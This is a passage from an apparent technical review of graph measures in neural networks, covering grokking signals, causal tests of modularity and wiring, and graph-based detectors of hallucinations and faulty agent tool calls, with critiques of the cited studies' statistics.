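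The defect may also give false alarms. Xu reports no false positives among six runs without weight decay, but shows only that none of them grokked, without showing that the defect stayed low. In earlier experiments on modular arithmetic, the defect grew 30- to 50-fold in runs that did not grok, above the tenfold threshold.

### Weight spectra and a later collapse

Test accuracy can also fall abruptly long after grokking. In *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, Prakash and Martin (2026) trained a feedforward network without weight decay on 1,000 MNIST images for 10 million steps. Test accuracy rose sharply after about 100,000 steps, peaked at about 1 million, and then fell to about 50%, while training accuracy remained perfect. Test accuracy also collapsed in a small transformer trained on modular addition.

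Prakash and Martin study the eigenvalues of $W^\top W / N$, where $W$ is a layer's weight matrix and $N$ is its number of rows. This is close to a graph measure because, up to a constant factor, these eigenvalues are the squared eigenvalues of the layer's signed weight graph. In trained networks, the frequency of large eigenvalues $\lambda$ often falls roughly as $\lambda^{-\alpha}$, so a low $\alpha$ means that very large eigenvalues are relatively common. This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in multifractal analysis. According to the theory they use, layers generalize best when $\alpha$ is near 2 and overfit when it falls below 2.

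In the MNIST network, the average exponent was 4.0 before grokking, 2.9 at peak test accuracy and 1.1 after the collapse. But it did not fall below 2 until just after accuracy had dropped. In the transformer, the exponent of the layer examined rose to 3.1 during the collapse, so the direction of the change depends on the network.

Their main signal is what they call a correlation trap, an eigenvalue far larger than a random matrix should have, which they look for after shuffling the weights in a layer. No traps appeared in the MNIST network until test accuracy began to collapse, when the first hidden layer developed 7.5 traps on average and the second developed one. Because a trap is found after shuffling, it must come from the values of the weights, such as a few extremely large ones, rather than from which neurons connect to which.

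The other progress measures they tested, including the overall size of the weights and the share of inactive neurons, did not clearly identify the collapse. Traps can be found without data, but they appeared at the start of the collapse, so they could be used to detect it but not to forecast it. They also appeared in networks trained with weight decay, whose accuracy fell only slightly. Prakash and Martin found an unusual number of layers with $\alpha$ below 2 in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b, but did not test whether these layers harm performance.

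### The moment of measurement

Even a measure that clearly changes during grokking can mislead if researchers read it only once. Truong (2026), in *At-Grok Is Not Converged*, examined the effective rank of the embeddings, which estimates how many directions they use:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i s_i \log s_i\Big), \qquad s_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

Here $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the embedding matrix. If four of them are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is 4.

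In feedforward networks trained on modular arithmetic, the effective rank kept falling long after grokking, the delayed rise in test accuracy. It typically took another 17,000 to 18,000 steps to settle near its final value, about as many as grokking itself had taken. At grokking, the effective rank was three to five times its final value in these networks, compared with 1.3 to 1.5 times in a transformer.

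Measuring a network only at grokking can hide important differences. Truong trained networks with the overall size of the weights held at different levels. At two neighbouring levels, the effective rank was similar at grokking (46 and 48), but after 200,000 steps it was 42 at the first level and 12 at the second. The networks at the first level had generalized only partially and never compressed their embeddings.

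The lag also depends on the architecture. A transformer without layer normalization, which rescales activations within the network, had completed 87% of its compression by the time it grokked, compared with 25% for a transformer with it. This comparison used few training runs. Measurements taken at the end of training can also be unreliable, because effective rank may still fall after a long plateau. In some networks it stayed at about 22 after grokking, then fell to about 4 much later.

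Different measures can also change in a different order. Truong describes another 2026 study in which a measure based on the frequencies a network uses for modular addition reached its later level 500 to 3,000 steps before grokking. Studies of modularity or clustering could miss such differences in timing if they compared networks only at the moment of the jump, so they need to follow each measure through training, as Tang and colleagues did.

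### Forecasts for large models

Nobody appears to have used a graph measure to forecast a jump in ability in a large model. Xiao et al. and Huang et al. both followed models with billions of weights through training, but neither study tested a forecast. The early signals from class separation and the loss landscape come from much smaller networks. Grokking may also be a poor guide to large language models. They see much of their training text only once or a few times, so they may not go through a long period of perfect training accuracy and poor test accuracy.

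The Pythia checkpoints would allow a retrospective test. Researchers could choose an ability that improves abruptly even under a suitable smooth metric, use some of the models to set a threshold at which the graph measure predicts the gain, and apply that threshold unchanged to the others. They would also need to check for false alarms in models that never gain the ability. To be useful, a graph measure would have to predict the gain better than training loss, which developers already record. A 2024 study by Du and colleagues, cited by Xiao and colleagues, found that abilities appear in models with lower training loss, regardless of model size.

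## Does graph structure cause good performance or only accompany it?

Graph structure can't determine performance by itself, because networks with identical graphs can differ in accuracy. Two networks can also compute exactly the same outputs with very different weight graphs. Structure could still contribute to performance. Experiments that impose structure suggest that wiring helps when it matches the task, but that modularity and small-worldness have no consistent effect of their own.

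### Three explanations for a correlation

Suppose more modular networks are more accurate. The modules might help the network compute, or a third factor, such as dropout or longer training, might produce both modules and accuracy. The modules might also be a by-product that learning a good solution tends to leave in the weights, in which case the network would do just as well without them.

| Explanation | If researchers impose the structure | If they prevent it | Correlation among networks with the same size and training |
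|---|---|---|---|
| The structure helps | Performance rises | Performance falls | Remains |
| A third factor produces both | No change | No change | Disappears, if the factor is one of those held fixed |
| By-product of learning | No change | No change | Can remain |

Controlling for confounders can rule out a third factor, but distinguishing a helpful structure from a by-product requires an intervention. One option is to hold the structure fixed and change something else. For example, if dropout improves accuracy by making networks modular, it should stop helping when researchers hold modularity fixed.

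However, interventions rarely change only the graph structure. A penalty that produces modules usually shrinks the weights too, so the comparison needs a control that shrinks the weights equally without producing modules.

### Changing the graph but not the function

Many networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, z)$, which passes positive numbers through and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 makes its activation ten times larger, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 cancels this exactly:

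$$\frac{v}{10}\,\max(0,\ 10wx + 10b) = v\,\max(0,\ wx + b)$$

The rescaling does change the weight graph. If a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights each total 1, its strength rises from 2 to 10.1, enough to make an ordinary neuron look like a hub.

Rescaling a neuron can also change a network's cuts. For example, suppose a network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and two outputs, wired as two chains with weights of 1, plus a weak connection of 0.2 from the second input to the first hidden neuron. Dividing the network into its two chains gives an n-cut of 0.10 before the first hidden neuron is rescaled and 0.42 afterward. The best division into two groups now puts the second input with the first chain, giving an n-cut of 0.37. A clustering algorithm could therefore find different modules in two networks that compute the same function.

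Performance can also change while the graph stays the same. If we swap the labels of the output neurons for "3" and "8" in a digit classifier with 98% accuracy, the graph is unchanged, but the classifier now gets nearly all the 3s and 8s wrong, so its accuracy falls to about 78%.

Weight graphs can still correlate with accuracy because the scales that training produces aren't random. An L2 penalty, for example, is smallest when the sum of a neuron's squared incoming weights equals the sum of its squared outgoing weights, so networks trained with one tend towards comparable scales. Scale also affects how fast weights change during training. A feature of the weight graph could therefore help a network learn even if it doesn't affect the function that the trained network computes.

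Correlations between neurons avoid the rescaling problem, because multiplying an activation by 10 doesn't change its correlation with anything. But rotating the representation, which replaces each value with a mixture of the old ones, does change the correlations. For example, if two uncorrelated values have variances of 4 and 1, rotating them by 45 degrees produces two values with a correlation of 0.6, which adds an edge to the graph.

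Such a rotation would normally change the function a ReLU layer computes, because ReLU acts on each neuron separately. Transformer layers, however, pass information through a shared list of numbers called the residual stream, which they read and write mostly through weight matrices. Apart from some details of normalization, rotating this list and adjusting the matrices to match leaves the model's outputs unchanged.

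The queries in an attention head can be changed in even more ways without affecting the head's output. The head uses queries only in dot products with a second set of vectors, the keys, so a matching change to the keys can undo any invertible linear transformation of the queries. In many models, position encoding restricts which transformations can be undone this way, but it usually still allows the queries to be stretched along some directions.

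Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) gives the same result after any invertible linear transformation. Huang and colleagues use a variant called SVCCA, which first discards the directions in which a head's queries vary least. According to *The Geometry of Updates* (2026), rotation and uniform rescaling don't change SVCCA's result, but other linear transformations can. Suppose two directions account for 99.5% and 0.5% of the variance in a head's queries. With a threshold of 99%, SVCCA keeps only the first. Stretching the second tenfold raises its share to about a third, so SVCCA keeps both. Huang and colleagues add up the correlations over the directions they keep, so the head's similarity to other heads can rise even though its attention weights are the same.

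Using attention heads as the graph's nodes is better justified. Each head calculates its own attention weights, so mixing two heads would generally change what the model does.

| Measure | After rescaling one neuron | After a rotation | After any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Node strength, n-cut or weighted $Q$ of a weight graph | Changes | Changes | Changes |
| Unweighted graph of a pruned network | Same | Changes | Changes |
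| Correlations between neurons | Same | Changes | Changes |
| Linear CKA | Changes | Same | Changes |
| SVCCA | Can change | Same | Can change |
| Plain CCA | Same | Same | Same |

Linear CKA (centred kernel alignment) resembles CCA but gives more weight to directions with more variance. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith et al., 2019) found that CKA identified consistent relationships between the layers of networks trained from different random starting weights, while CCA and SVCCA did not. CCA is unaffected by more transformations than CKA, but that doesn't make it more reliable. Rebuilding the graph of attention heads with CKA would show whether the small-world trend depends on the choice of similarity measure.

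### Modules that single neurons don't reveal

A network can have separate parts for separate tasks even if none of its neurons specialize. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, studied recurrent networks with 256 neurons that had learned 11 tasks from cognitive science. They focused on two tasks that share no computation: responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and reporting which of two stimuli is stronger.

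Their test comes from the study of brain damage. In a double dissociation, damage to one part impairs the first task but not the second, and damage to another part does the reverse. They measure this with

$$\text{DDI} = \max\big(0,\ \min(s_1, s_2) - \max(c_1, c_2)\big)$$

where $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the drops in accuracy on the tasks that the two lesions target, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the drops on the other task. If the targeted tasks lose 60 and 50 percentage points and the others lose 10 and 5, the index is 0.40.

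They first chose neurons for each task by how much each neuron's activity varied during that task. They then looked for a rotation, and finally a more general linear map, that would separate the network's activity into one part for each task and a remainder. To lesion a part, they set it to zero at every time step and reversed the transformation.

| How the parts are defined | Softplus networks | Tanh networks |
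|---|---|---|
| Sets of neurons | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a general linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

Softplus is a smooth version of ReLU, and tanh limits each activation to between −1 and 1. Even a search for a better division of the tanh networks' neurons reached only 0.08. The two tasks rely on separable activity in these networks, but nearly every neuron takes part in both.

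A rotation of 256 values has 32,640 adjustable parameters, so fitting one allows many more ways to produce a separation than choosing neurons does. Saha and colleagues tested the lesions on new data, which makes it less likely that the separation is due only to overfitting.

They found a similar pattern in larger models, though they did not lesion these models. In Swin-Base, an image model, they looked for one part that represents a picture's style and another that represents its content. Nearest neighbours in the style part shared a picture's style 1.1 times as often as neighbours in the content part when the parts were sets of neurons, 7.2 times after a rotation, and 16.1 times after a general linear map. This shows that style and content information can be separated, but not that the model uses them separately.

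A low modularity score on a graph of neurons therefore doesn't show that a network lacks modules. The weak links between modularity and accuracy in earlier studies might partly reflect a poor choice of nodes. But Saha and colleagues didn't test whether networks with more separable tasks perform better, so their results don't show that modules improve performance.

### Making long connections costly

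One way to impose structure is to give every neuron a position and penalize long connections. Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, call their version brain-inspired modular training. It adds a cost to the training loss,

$$\lambda \sum d_{ij}\,|w_{ij}|$$

where $d_{ij}$ is the distance between two neurons and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. If all distances are equal, this is an ordinary L1 penalty. The method also swaps the positions of neurons in the same layer when that shortens their connections. A swap changes neither the network's function nor any graph measure, because the same neurons remain connected.

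The networks became sparse and developed modules that were visible in diagrams, but they didn't perform better:

| Task | Ordinary training | With the wiring cost |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, accuracy | 98.5% | 98.0% |
| Modular addition, accuracy | 100% | 100% |
| Formula with independent parts, loss | 0.0058 | 0.0074 |
| Formula with shared parts, loss | 0.000011 | 0.000085 |

On MNIST, the number of errors rises by a third. But in one small regression problem, the method had a lower loss than an L1 penalty alone, which suggests that if a network must be sparse, keeping its connections local may preserve more accuracy.

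In the modular addition network, disabling one of its three modules reduced accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, so this network depends on its modules. But a network trained without the wiring cost also reached 100%, which shows that the task doesn't require this modular arrangement.

Jascha Achterberg and colleagues introduced a related penalty for recurrent networks in 2023. It multiplies each weight by the distance between its two neurons and by their communicability, which measures how well routes of all lengths connect them. In *Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity* (2024), Sheeran, Ham and colleagues trained many such networks and found that they became more modular than controls with an L1 penalty. However, they analyzed only networks that passed an accuracy threshold (90% on a simple memory task). This selection hides any effect of the penalty on accuracy,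 though the results do show that networks with different modularity can pass the same threshold.

Some of the resulting structure may also come from sparsity. In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning* (2025), modularity rose steadily as the distance penalty increased, but a plain L1 penalty raised clustering more than the distance penalty did.

Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, directly compared the accuracy of different network designs. They trained recurrent networks of 312 neurons on three decision tasks, with 20 runs per design. Some designs took neuron positions from a mouse's visual cortex, and some took starting weights from the correlated activity of the same mouse's neurons. The communicability term was either a direct penalty, as in Achterberg's method, or a penalty for differing from the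 distribution measured in the mouse.

| Starting weights | Positions | Communicability term | Small-world index | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | None | None | About 1 | 62.5% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Random | Grid | Direct | 1.5–2.5 | 62.4% | About 50% | About 50% |
| Random | Mouse | Direct | 1.5–2.5 | 62.8% | 81.2% | 93.9% |
| Mouse | Mouse | Direct | 1.5–2.5 | 91.7% | 86.5% | 94.8% |
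| Mouse | Mouse | Matched to mouse | About 1 | 98.5% | 88.0% | 95.1% |

The design in the second row, which is close to Achterberg's method, had small-world structure but did no better than the simple network in the first row. The most accurate design, in the last row, had small-worldness close to that of a random network and was only weakly modular.

Accuracy depended most on the starting weights, but apparently not on which neurons they connected. When Shakiba and colleagues shuffled the mouse-derived weights among pairs of neurons before training, accuracy stayed about as high. The simple network is also a weak baseline. Sheeran and colleagues got both spatial and L1 networks above 90% on what appears to be the same first task, so better-chosen random starting weights might close much of the gap.

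The mouse positions seem to have helped. With random starting weights and the direct penalty, they raised accuracy on the second task from about 50% to 81.2%. But the small-world index was in the same range with grid positions, so it doesn't explain the difference.

### Keeping the wiring but scrambling the inputs

*The Computational Value of Sensory-Aligned Receptive Fields Depends on Neuronal Expressivity* (Adorante, Spieler and Levina, 2026) separates the shape of a graph from its fit to the task. Its recurrent networks learned to recognize spoken digits from 700 input channels, one for each sound frequency. Each neuron in the structured networks received a band of neighbouring frequencies, while each neuron in the controls received about as many frequencies chosen at random.

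With 110 neurons, the structured networks were 2.5 percentage points more accurate. The researchers then shuffled the order of the input channels, identically for every recording, and applied the same wiring rules. This kept the pattern of connections but gave each neuron unrelated frequencies. The advantage disappeared (−0.5 points, not significantly different from zero).

In a second task, recognizing hand gestures from a motion-sensitive camera, each structured neuron received inputs for a single direction of motion. The structured neurons had a 4.6-point advantage with the original inputs and a 0.4-point disadvantage after scrambling.

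Scrambling doesn't change clustering, path length or modularity, because these measures don't depend on what the inputs mean. So none of them could have predicted the improvement, even though the wiring caused it.

Adorante and colleagues also arranged the connections among the recurrent neurons into modules or a small-world ring, keeping the number of connections fixed. Neither arrangement consistently improved on random connections, although the paper doesn't give the accuracies. Their explanation is that brains benefit from such patterns because long connections take more resources than short ones, a constraint their networks don't have.

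In the spoken-digit networks, the benefit of well-matched inputs fell to zero when each neuron had eight or more internal memory units. Wiring may therefore matter less in networks whose neurons can compute more.

### Following whole paths

Single connections may also be the wrong thing to measure. In a recurrent network, information enters the hidden layer, passes through it once per time step and then leaves, so it travels along paths of several connections. Sharma, Goodman and Akarca (2026), in *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation*, combine these paths with

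$$R = \sum_{k=2}^{L+1} (\alpha W^*)^k$$

where $W^*$ is the matrix of all the network's weights divided by its largest eigenvalue, $L$ is the number of time steps, and $\alpha$ is 0.8, which makes longer paths count less. Each entry of the $k$-th power adds up the products of the weights along every path of $k$ connections between two units. The part of $R$ that links inputs to outputs avoids the rescaling problem, because a factor of 10 on the way into a hidden neuron cancels the factor of 1/10 on the way out.

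In small networks trained on four tasks, such as averaging groups of noisy inputs, this part of $R$ correlated at 0.92 to 0.99 with the best possible solution, while the weights between hidden neurons correlated at only 0.03 to 0.24.

The comparison is biased against the weights, however, because hidden neurons are numbered arbitrarily. Even a perfectly modular hidden layer would have a correlation near zero if its neurons were listed in random order. The high correlation for $R$ is unsurprising, since $R$ approximately multiplies out the network's own calculation. $R$ helps explain how the weights produce the function, but not why one network performs better than another.

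Sharma and colleagues then penalized the paths from inputs to outputs instead of the individual weights. The best of these networks had lower test error than the best L1 networks on both tasks. But the best L1 penalty was the weakest of the ten they tested, so a weaker one might have narrowed the gap.

### What lesions and pruning can show

Disabling hubs severely damages language models, which shows that the models use those neurons but not that their connections make them important. Comparing hubs with less connected neurons of the same activation size would test whether activation size explains the damage instead.

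Another option is to match the neurons on gradient importance, which measures how strongly the model's loss responds to a tiny change in a neuron's output. This tests whether the graph helps predict damage beyond what gradients already predict. But if a hub's connections cause its high gradient importance, matching on that importance could hide a real causal effect.

Pruning studies need such controls too. Huang and colleagues use graph scores to decide how to distribute the pruning, but their main experiments don't compare this with using gradient importance, which tends to be high in the heads their method spares. If both worked equally well, the graph scores might just be an indirect measure of importance.

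A lesion cannot remove a trained network's organization without also damaging other things the network has learned. Shuffling the weights, for example, would destroy its modules but also nearly everything else it had learned. To test whether organization affects performance, researchers have to impose or prevent it during training.

### The case for a causal role and the case against

The best evidence that graph structure affects performance comes from experiments in which researchers chose the wiring, because the network's accuracy can't have influenced that choice. Rewiring a ring-shaped network raised ImageNet accuracy without adding connections, and matching a neuron's inputs to the task improved speech and gesture recognition. Evolved networks provide weaker evidence. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos* (2026),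 the networks that best predicted chaotic systems stayed within a narrow range of modularity while evolution reduced the cost of their connections. This may be because leaving that range harms prediction, but the networks may also have simply kept the modularity of their original design.

Large changes in the usual graph measures often leave accuracy unchanged, which is evidence against a causal role. Filan and colleagues modified the starting weights of MNIST networks, which made the networks much more modular but hardly changed their accuracy. Arya and Lee found that error fell as communities became less distinct. Modular and small-world wiring did not consistently improve the performance of recurrent networks, and Shakiba and colleagues' most accurate design had little of either property.

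These results are compatible if performance depends on which units are connected and what information they carry. Clustering, path length and modularity measure neither, so they can stay the same when the wiring stops being useful. When these properties do correlate with accuracy, they are usually more likely to be by-products or to share a cause with accuracy than to improve it. The exception is a task made of independent parts, where modularity directly measures whether the network's structure matches the task.

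For large language models, the evidence comes only from correlations, lesions and pruning. Researchers could test causation directly by training small language models with wiring penalties of different strengths, alongside controls with an L1 penalty that produces the same density and weight sizes. If graph structure improves performance, models with more of it should have lower perplexity than their matched controls, and this advantage should disappear when an additional penalty prevents the structure from forming.

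## Could graph measures serve as cheap monitoring signals?

A graph measure can be a useful monitoring signal even if it only correlates with good performance and doesn't cause it. To be worth monitoring, it has to take little compute, appear early enough to act on, stay reliable when the model or task changes, and add information to what developers already record. Compute is rarely the main obstacle. The last condition is harder to meet, because for most graph measures, either a simpler statistic does about as well or nobody has tried one for comparison.

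The statistic a graph measure must beat depends on the use. During training, it is the loss on held-out data. For judging a finished model without data, it is the size or variance of the weights. For catching errors while a language model is in use, it is the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens, which are often lower when the model is uncertain. Neural persistence was no better than the variance of the weights for deciding when to stop training.

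### What the graphs cost

Zheng and colleagues calculated correlation graphs for models as large as Qwen2.5-14B. Each layer of that model has 5,120 neurons, so its correlation matrix has over 26 million entries. Computing the matrix for a text of 1,000 tokens takes about 52 billion arithmetic operations, under 0.2% of the number needed to run the model on the text.

Storage is a bigger problem. At four bytes per entry, one matrix takes up 105 megabytes, and the matrices for 10,000 texts would take up a terabyte. A linear probe would also need 26 million coefficients. For larger models, Zheng and colleagues therefore dropped weak edges and developed a probe that shares coefficients among neurons, so the number of coefficients grows linearly with the number of neurons rather than quadratically.

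Graphs of attention heads have fewer nodes but need more computation per edge. A model with 40 layers of 40 heads has 1,600 heads, or about 1.28 million pairs, and the small-world index requires a canonical correlation analysis of every pair. At one millisecond each, that takes 21 minutes. The index also requires randomized copies of a graph with about 320,000 edges. This is little computation compared with training a large model, but the index requires first running the model on hundreds of puzzles, which already gives its loss on them.

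By contrast, computing the variance of all the weights requires no data and about as much arithmetic as processing one or two tokens. Measuring the loss of a 14-billion-weight model on a million held-out tokens takes around 30 quadrillion operations, or under two minutes on a processor that sustains 300 trillion operations per second. The loss is also a direct measure of performance.

Statistics that need no data are most useful to people who download a model without knowing how its developers trained it. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2021) compared several on hundreds of public models. The size of the weights correlated well with reported test accuracy among well-trained models, but often could not distinguish them from poorly trained ones. Measures based on the power-law exponent of the weight spectrum did much better.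 These are close to graph measures, so they may be the best candidates when no data are available.

### Forecasting accuracy early in training

Developers often take a model that someone else has trained and fine-tune it for a new task. Fine-tuning every candidate model to the end takes a lot of computation, which a good forecast of final performance after a few passes through the data would reduce. *Network properties determine neural network performance* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) bases such a forecast on a measure called neural capacitance.

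Each node in their graph is a weight instead of a neuron. An edge joins two weights in successive layers that meet at a neuron, and its strength $P_{ij}$ is how much a change in one weight alters the error gradient of the other:

$$P_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 C}{\partial w_i\,\partial w_j}, \qquad \beta = \frac{\sum_i s_i^{\text{out}}\, s_i^{\text{in}}}{\sum_i s_i^{\text{in}}}$$

Here $C$ is the training error, $s_i^{\text{in}}$ and $s_i^{\text{out}}$ are the total strengths of node $i$'s incoming and outgoing edges, and $\beta$ is the neural capacitance. The formula comes from research on the resilience of networks such as ecosystems. If every edge in the two joined triangles runs both ways, the formula gives 34/14 = 2.43, slightly above the average degree of 2.33.

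Calculating capacitance for a whole network would take too much computation. Jiang and colleagues instead replace the model's output layer with a small block of layers and calculate capacitance for that block alone. The block's random weights stay fixed while the layers below it are trained. The graph therefore describes the connections in the added block rather than those in the model they are testing, although the model's activations affect the graph's edge strengths.

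Capacitance approaches zero as training converges, so Jiang and colleagues forecast final validation accuracy by extrapolating to zero capacitance. They record capacitance and validation accuracy after each early pass through the data and fit a straight line. For example, if capacitance falls from 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.2 while accuracy rises from 60% to 70% to 75%, the forecast is 80%. This is learning-curve extrapolation with capacitance in place of time, so it still requires labelled validation data.

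They fine-tuned 17 ImageNet models on five datasets for 50 passes each. The table gives the rank correlation between each forecast and final test accuracy. "Best so far" uses the highest validation accuracy seen so far, and "curve" is a dedicated method for extrapolating learning curves.

| Dataset | Capacitance, 5 passes | Best so far, 5 | Curve, 5 | Capacitance, 10 passes | Best so far, 10 | Curve, 10 |
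|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.85 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| House numbers | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.95 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Bird species | 0.74 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.61 | – |

Capacitance did better than the best accuracy so far in nine of ten comparisons and tied in the other. With only 17 models, the small differences could be due to chance, but the one on Fashion-MNIST is large. On CIFAR-100, a measure that needs no fine-tuning did slightly better, at 0.82, though it scored close to zero on Fashion-MNIST and bird species.

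Calculating capacitance takes about 1.3 times as long as training for the same number of passes. Jiang and colleagues estimate that ten observations take 13% of the time of a full run of 100 passes, but this leaves out the ten passes of training that produce the observations, which bring the total to 23%. A fairer comparison therefore compares capacitance after five passes, which takes about as long as 11.5 passes of training when the training itself is included, with the best accuracy after ten. Capacitance still does better on four of the five datasets.

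It is less clear that the graph is responsible. *Neural Capacitance* (Jiang, Pedapati and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same work, derives an explicit formula for plain feedforward networks. The formula combines sums of activations and gradients over whole layers, with no term for which neurons connect to which. Doubling every gradient doubles the result. Gradients also tend to shrink overall as training converges, so their overall size could replace capacitance in the same straight-line fit. Neither version includes this simpler predictor in its main comparison.

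Rank correlation also treats a 0.1 percentage point difference in accuracy between two models the same as a 10 point difference. Developers would want to know how much accuracy they lose by choosing the model with the best forecast. Someone training one large language model has no candidates to rank, so capacitance would be useful to them only if it predicted final performance better than extrapolating the loss curve does.

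### Detecting hallucinations

Monitoring a language model in use is a different problem because it requires judging whether a particular output is wrong. Binkowski and colleagues (2025) built a detector for hallucinations, which are fluent statements that are false or that the model's sources don't support. The detector takes the largest eigenvalues of each attention head's Laplacian, combines them across all heads and layers, and compresses them to 512 numbers. A logistic regression then learns to separate right answers from wrong ones, using labels from another language model.

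The detector was tested on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights and six sets of questions. Its AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5. With Llama-3.1-8B on trivia questions, the AUC was 0.89, compared with 0.84 for the eigenvalues of the attention matrix itself. The comparison included only methods that use attention, so it does not show whether the detector beats token probabilities.

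Zheng and colleagues tested whether their correlation graphs could help detect false answers. They paired each of the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, with several true and false answers, for a total of 5,918 short texts. In three small models, a probe on the correlations classified these texts as true or false more accurately than probes on activations, by up to 9.73%. For over 80% of the questions, the graphs for two true answers or two false answers were more alike than the graphs for a true answer and a false one.

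But the models did not generate these answers. The test shows that a probe can detect false statements in text the model reads, which may not be the same as detecting the model's own mistakes. A classifier given only the words might do as well if false answers differ in style. The texts are often only a few dozen tokens long, so unrelated neurons can show correlations of nearly 0.2 by chance. Zheng and colleagues present the test as a proof of concept.

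### Detecting faulty tool calls

An AI agent acts by calling tools, such as a program that makes a payment. Noël (2026), in *Spectral Guardrails for Agents in the Wild*, looked for calls that have the right format but use an invented function or a wrong value. The method builds one undirected attention graph per layer, as in *Geometry of Reason*, and calculates four measures. One is the second-smallest eigenvalue of the Laplacian $L$. The other three also use the tokens' hidden states $X$. Smoothness, for example, is

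$$1 - \frac{\operatorname{Tr}(X^\top L X)}{\lambda_{\max}\,\lVert X \rVert^2}$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. It is near 1 when tokens with strong attention between them have similar hidden states.

Three models each made 1,000 tool calls. The table compares perplexity, which needs only token probabilities, with smoothness in its best layer and with the best combination of five features.

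| Model | Faulty calls | Perplexity, AUC | Smoothness, AUC | Five features, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20.0% | 0.28 | 0.81 | 0.875 |
| Mistral 7B | 20.7% | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.900 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 21.7% | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.845 |

Perplexity's AUC of 0.28 for Qwen is as informative as 0.72, because reversing the threshold's direction converts one into the other. Noël nevertheless concludes that perplexity has no discriminative power for Qwen. Noël uses labelled examples to choose the direction for each spectral measure, and the direction for perplexity should be chosen the same way. The advantage of smoothness over perplexity is then 0.01 to 0.09.

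The five-feature results are clearly better, but there were over 260 million possible sets of five to choose from, since four measures in each of Llama's 32 layers make 128 features. Noël sets thresholds on separate calls, but the reported counts cover all the faulty calls among the 1,000. If those 1,000 calls were also used to choose the features, the scores are too high.

Noël's most prominent result is weaker than its detection rate suggests. Smoothness in layer 26 of Llama caught 213 of 217 faulty calls (98.2%), but only 23.6% of its alerts were correct. It therefore flagged about 900 of the 1,000 calls, including 88% of the valid ones. Flagging 900 calls at random would catch about 90% of the faulty ones, and 21.7% of those alerts would be correct. The feature's AUC was 0.541, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

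### A wider comparison with token probabilities

Khazem (2026), in *Thermodynamic Signatures of Reasoning*, compared spectral detectors with token probabilities across six models and six datasets. The paper's own method uses the whole spectrum of an undirected attention graph. One of its features is the sum of $e^{-\beta\lambda}$ over all eigenvalues $\lambda$, calculated for 20 values of $\beta$ (here an adjustable constant) to emphasize different parts of the spectrum.

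| Method | Learns from labelled answers | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest token probability | No | 0.530 |
| Perplexity | No | 0.639 |
| Laplacian eigenvalues | Yes | 0.698 |
| Noël's four measures | Yes | 0.739 |
| Khazem's full method | Yes | 0.763 |
| Khazem's method without training | No | 0.71 |

The spectral methods outperform perplexity, but the trained ones used labelled answers and, in Khazem's case, 90 features per layer, while perplexity is a single number. A logistic regression on several summaries of the token probabilities, such as the lowest and the average, would be a fairer baseline. The version without training is easier to compare with perplexity. It still needs some labelled examples to show whether high scores indicate errors or correct answers, because they indicated errors on four datasets and correct answers on the two mathematics datasets.

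The advantage also varied by task. On trivia questions, the better of the two token-probability measures scored 0.766, and the better of the two earlier spectral methods scored 0.760. On grade-school mathematics, the corresponding scores were 0.583 and 0.700. Combining the two kinds of signal might work better than using either alone, but Noël's and Khazem's main comparisons test one against the other.

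### From eigenvalues to attention sinks

Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz (2026), in *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, showed that the Laplacian eigenvalues in the 2025 detector can be replaced by something simpler. An example with three tokens illustrates why. Each row of the attention matrix shows how one token divides its attention among itself and the earlier tokens:

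$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 \\ 0.7 & 0.1 & 0.2 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first column shows the attention that token 1 receives, which averages (1 + 0.8 + 0.7)/3 = 0.833. Token 2 can receive attention only from itself and token 3, so its average is (0.2 + 0.1)/2 = 0.15. Token 3 receives 0.2, all from itself. The detector puts these averages on the diagonal of a matrix $D$ and subtracts $A$:

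$$L = D - A = \begin{pmatrix} -0.167 & 0 & 0 \\ -0.8 & -0.05 & 0 \\ -0.7 & -0.1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The matrix has only zeros above the diagonal, so its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries, −0.167, −0.05 and 0. A token's sink score is the average attention it receives, so each eigenvalue is a token's sink score minus that token's attention to itself.

Different graphs can therefore have the same eigenvalues. If token 2 divides its attention 0.75 and 0.25, and token 3 divides its attention 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the eigenvalues stay the same. The last eigenvalue is zero for every text, since the last token receives attention only from itself. These eigenvalues cannot show whether the graph has a bottleneck in the flow of information, which the 2025 paper hypothesized to be the cause of hallucinations.

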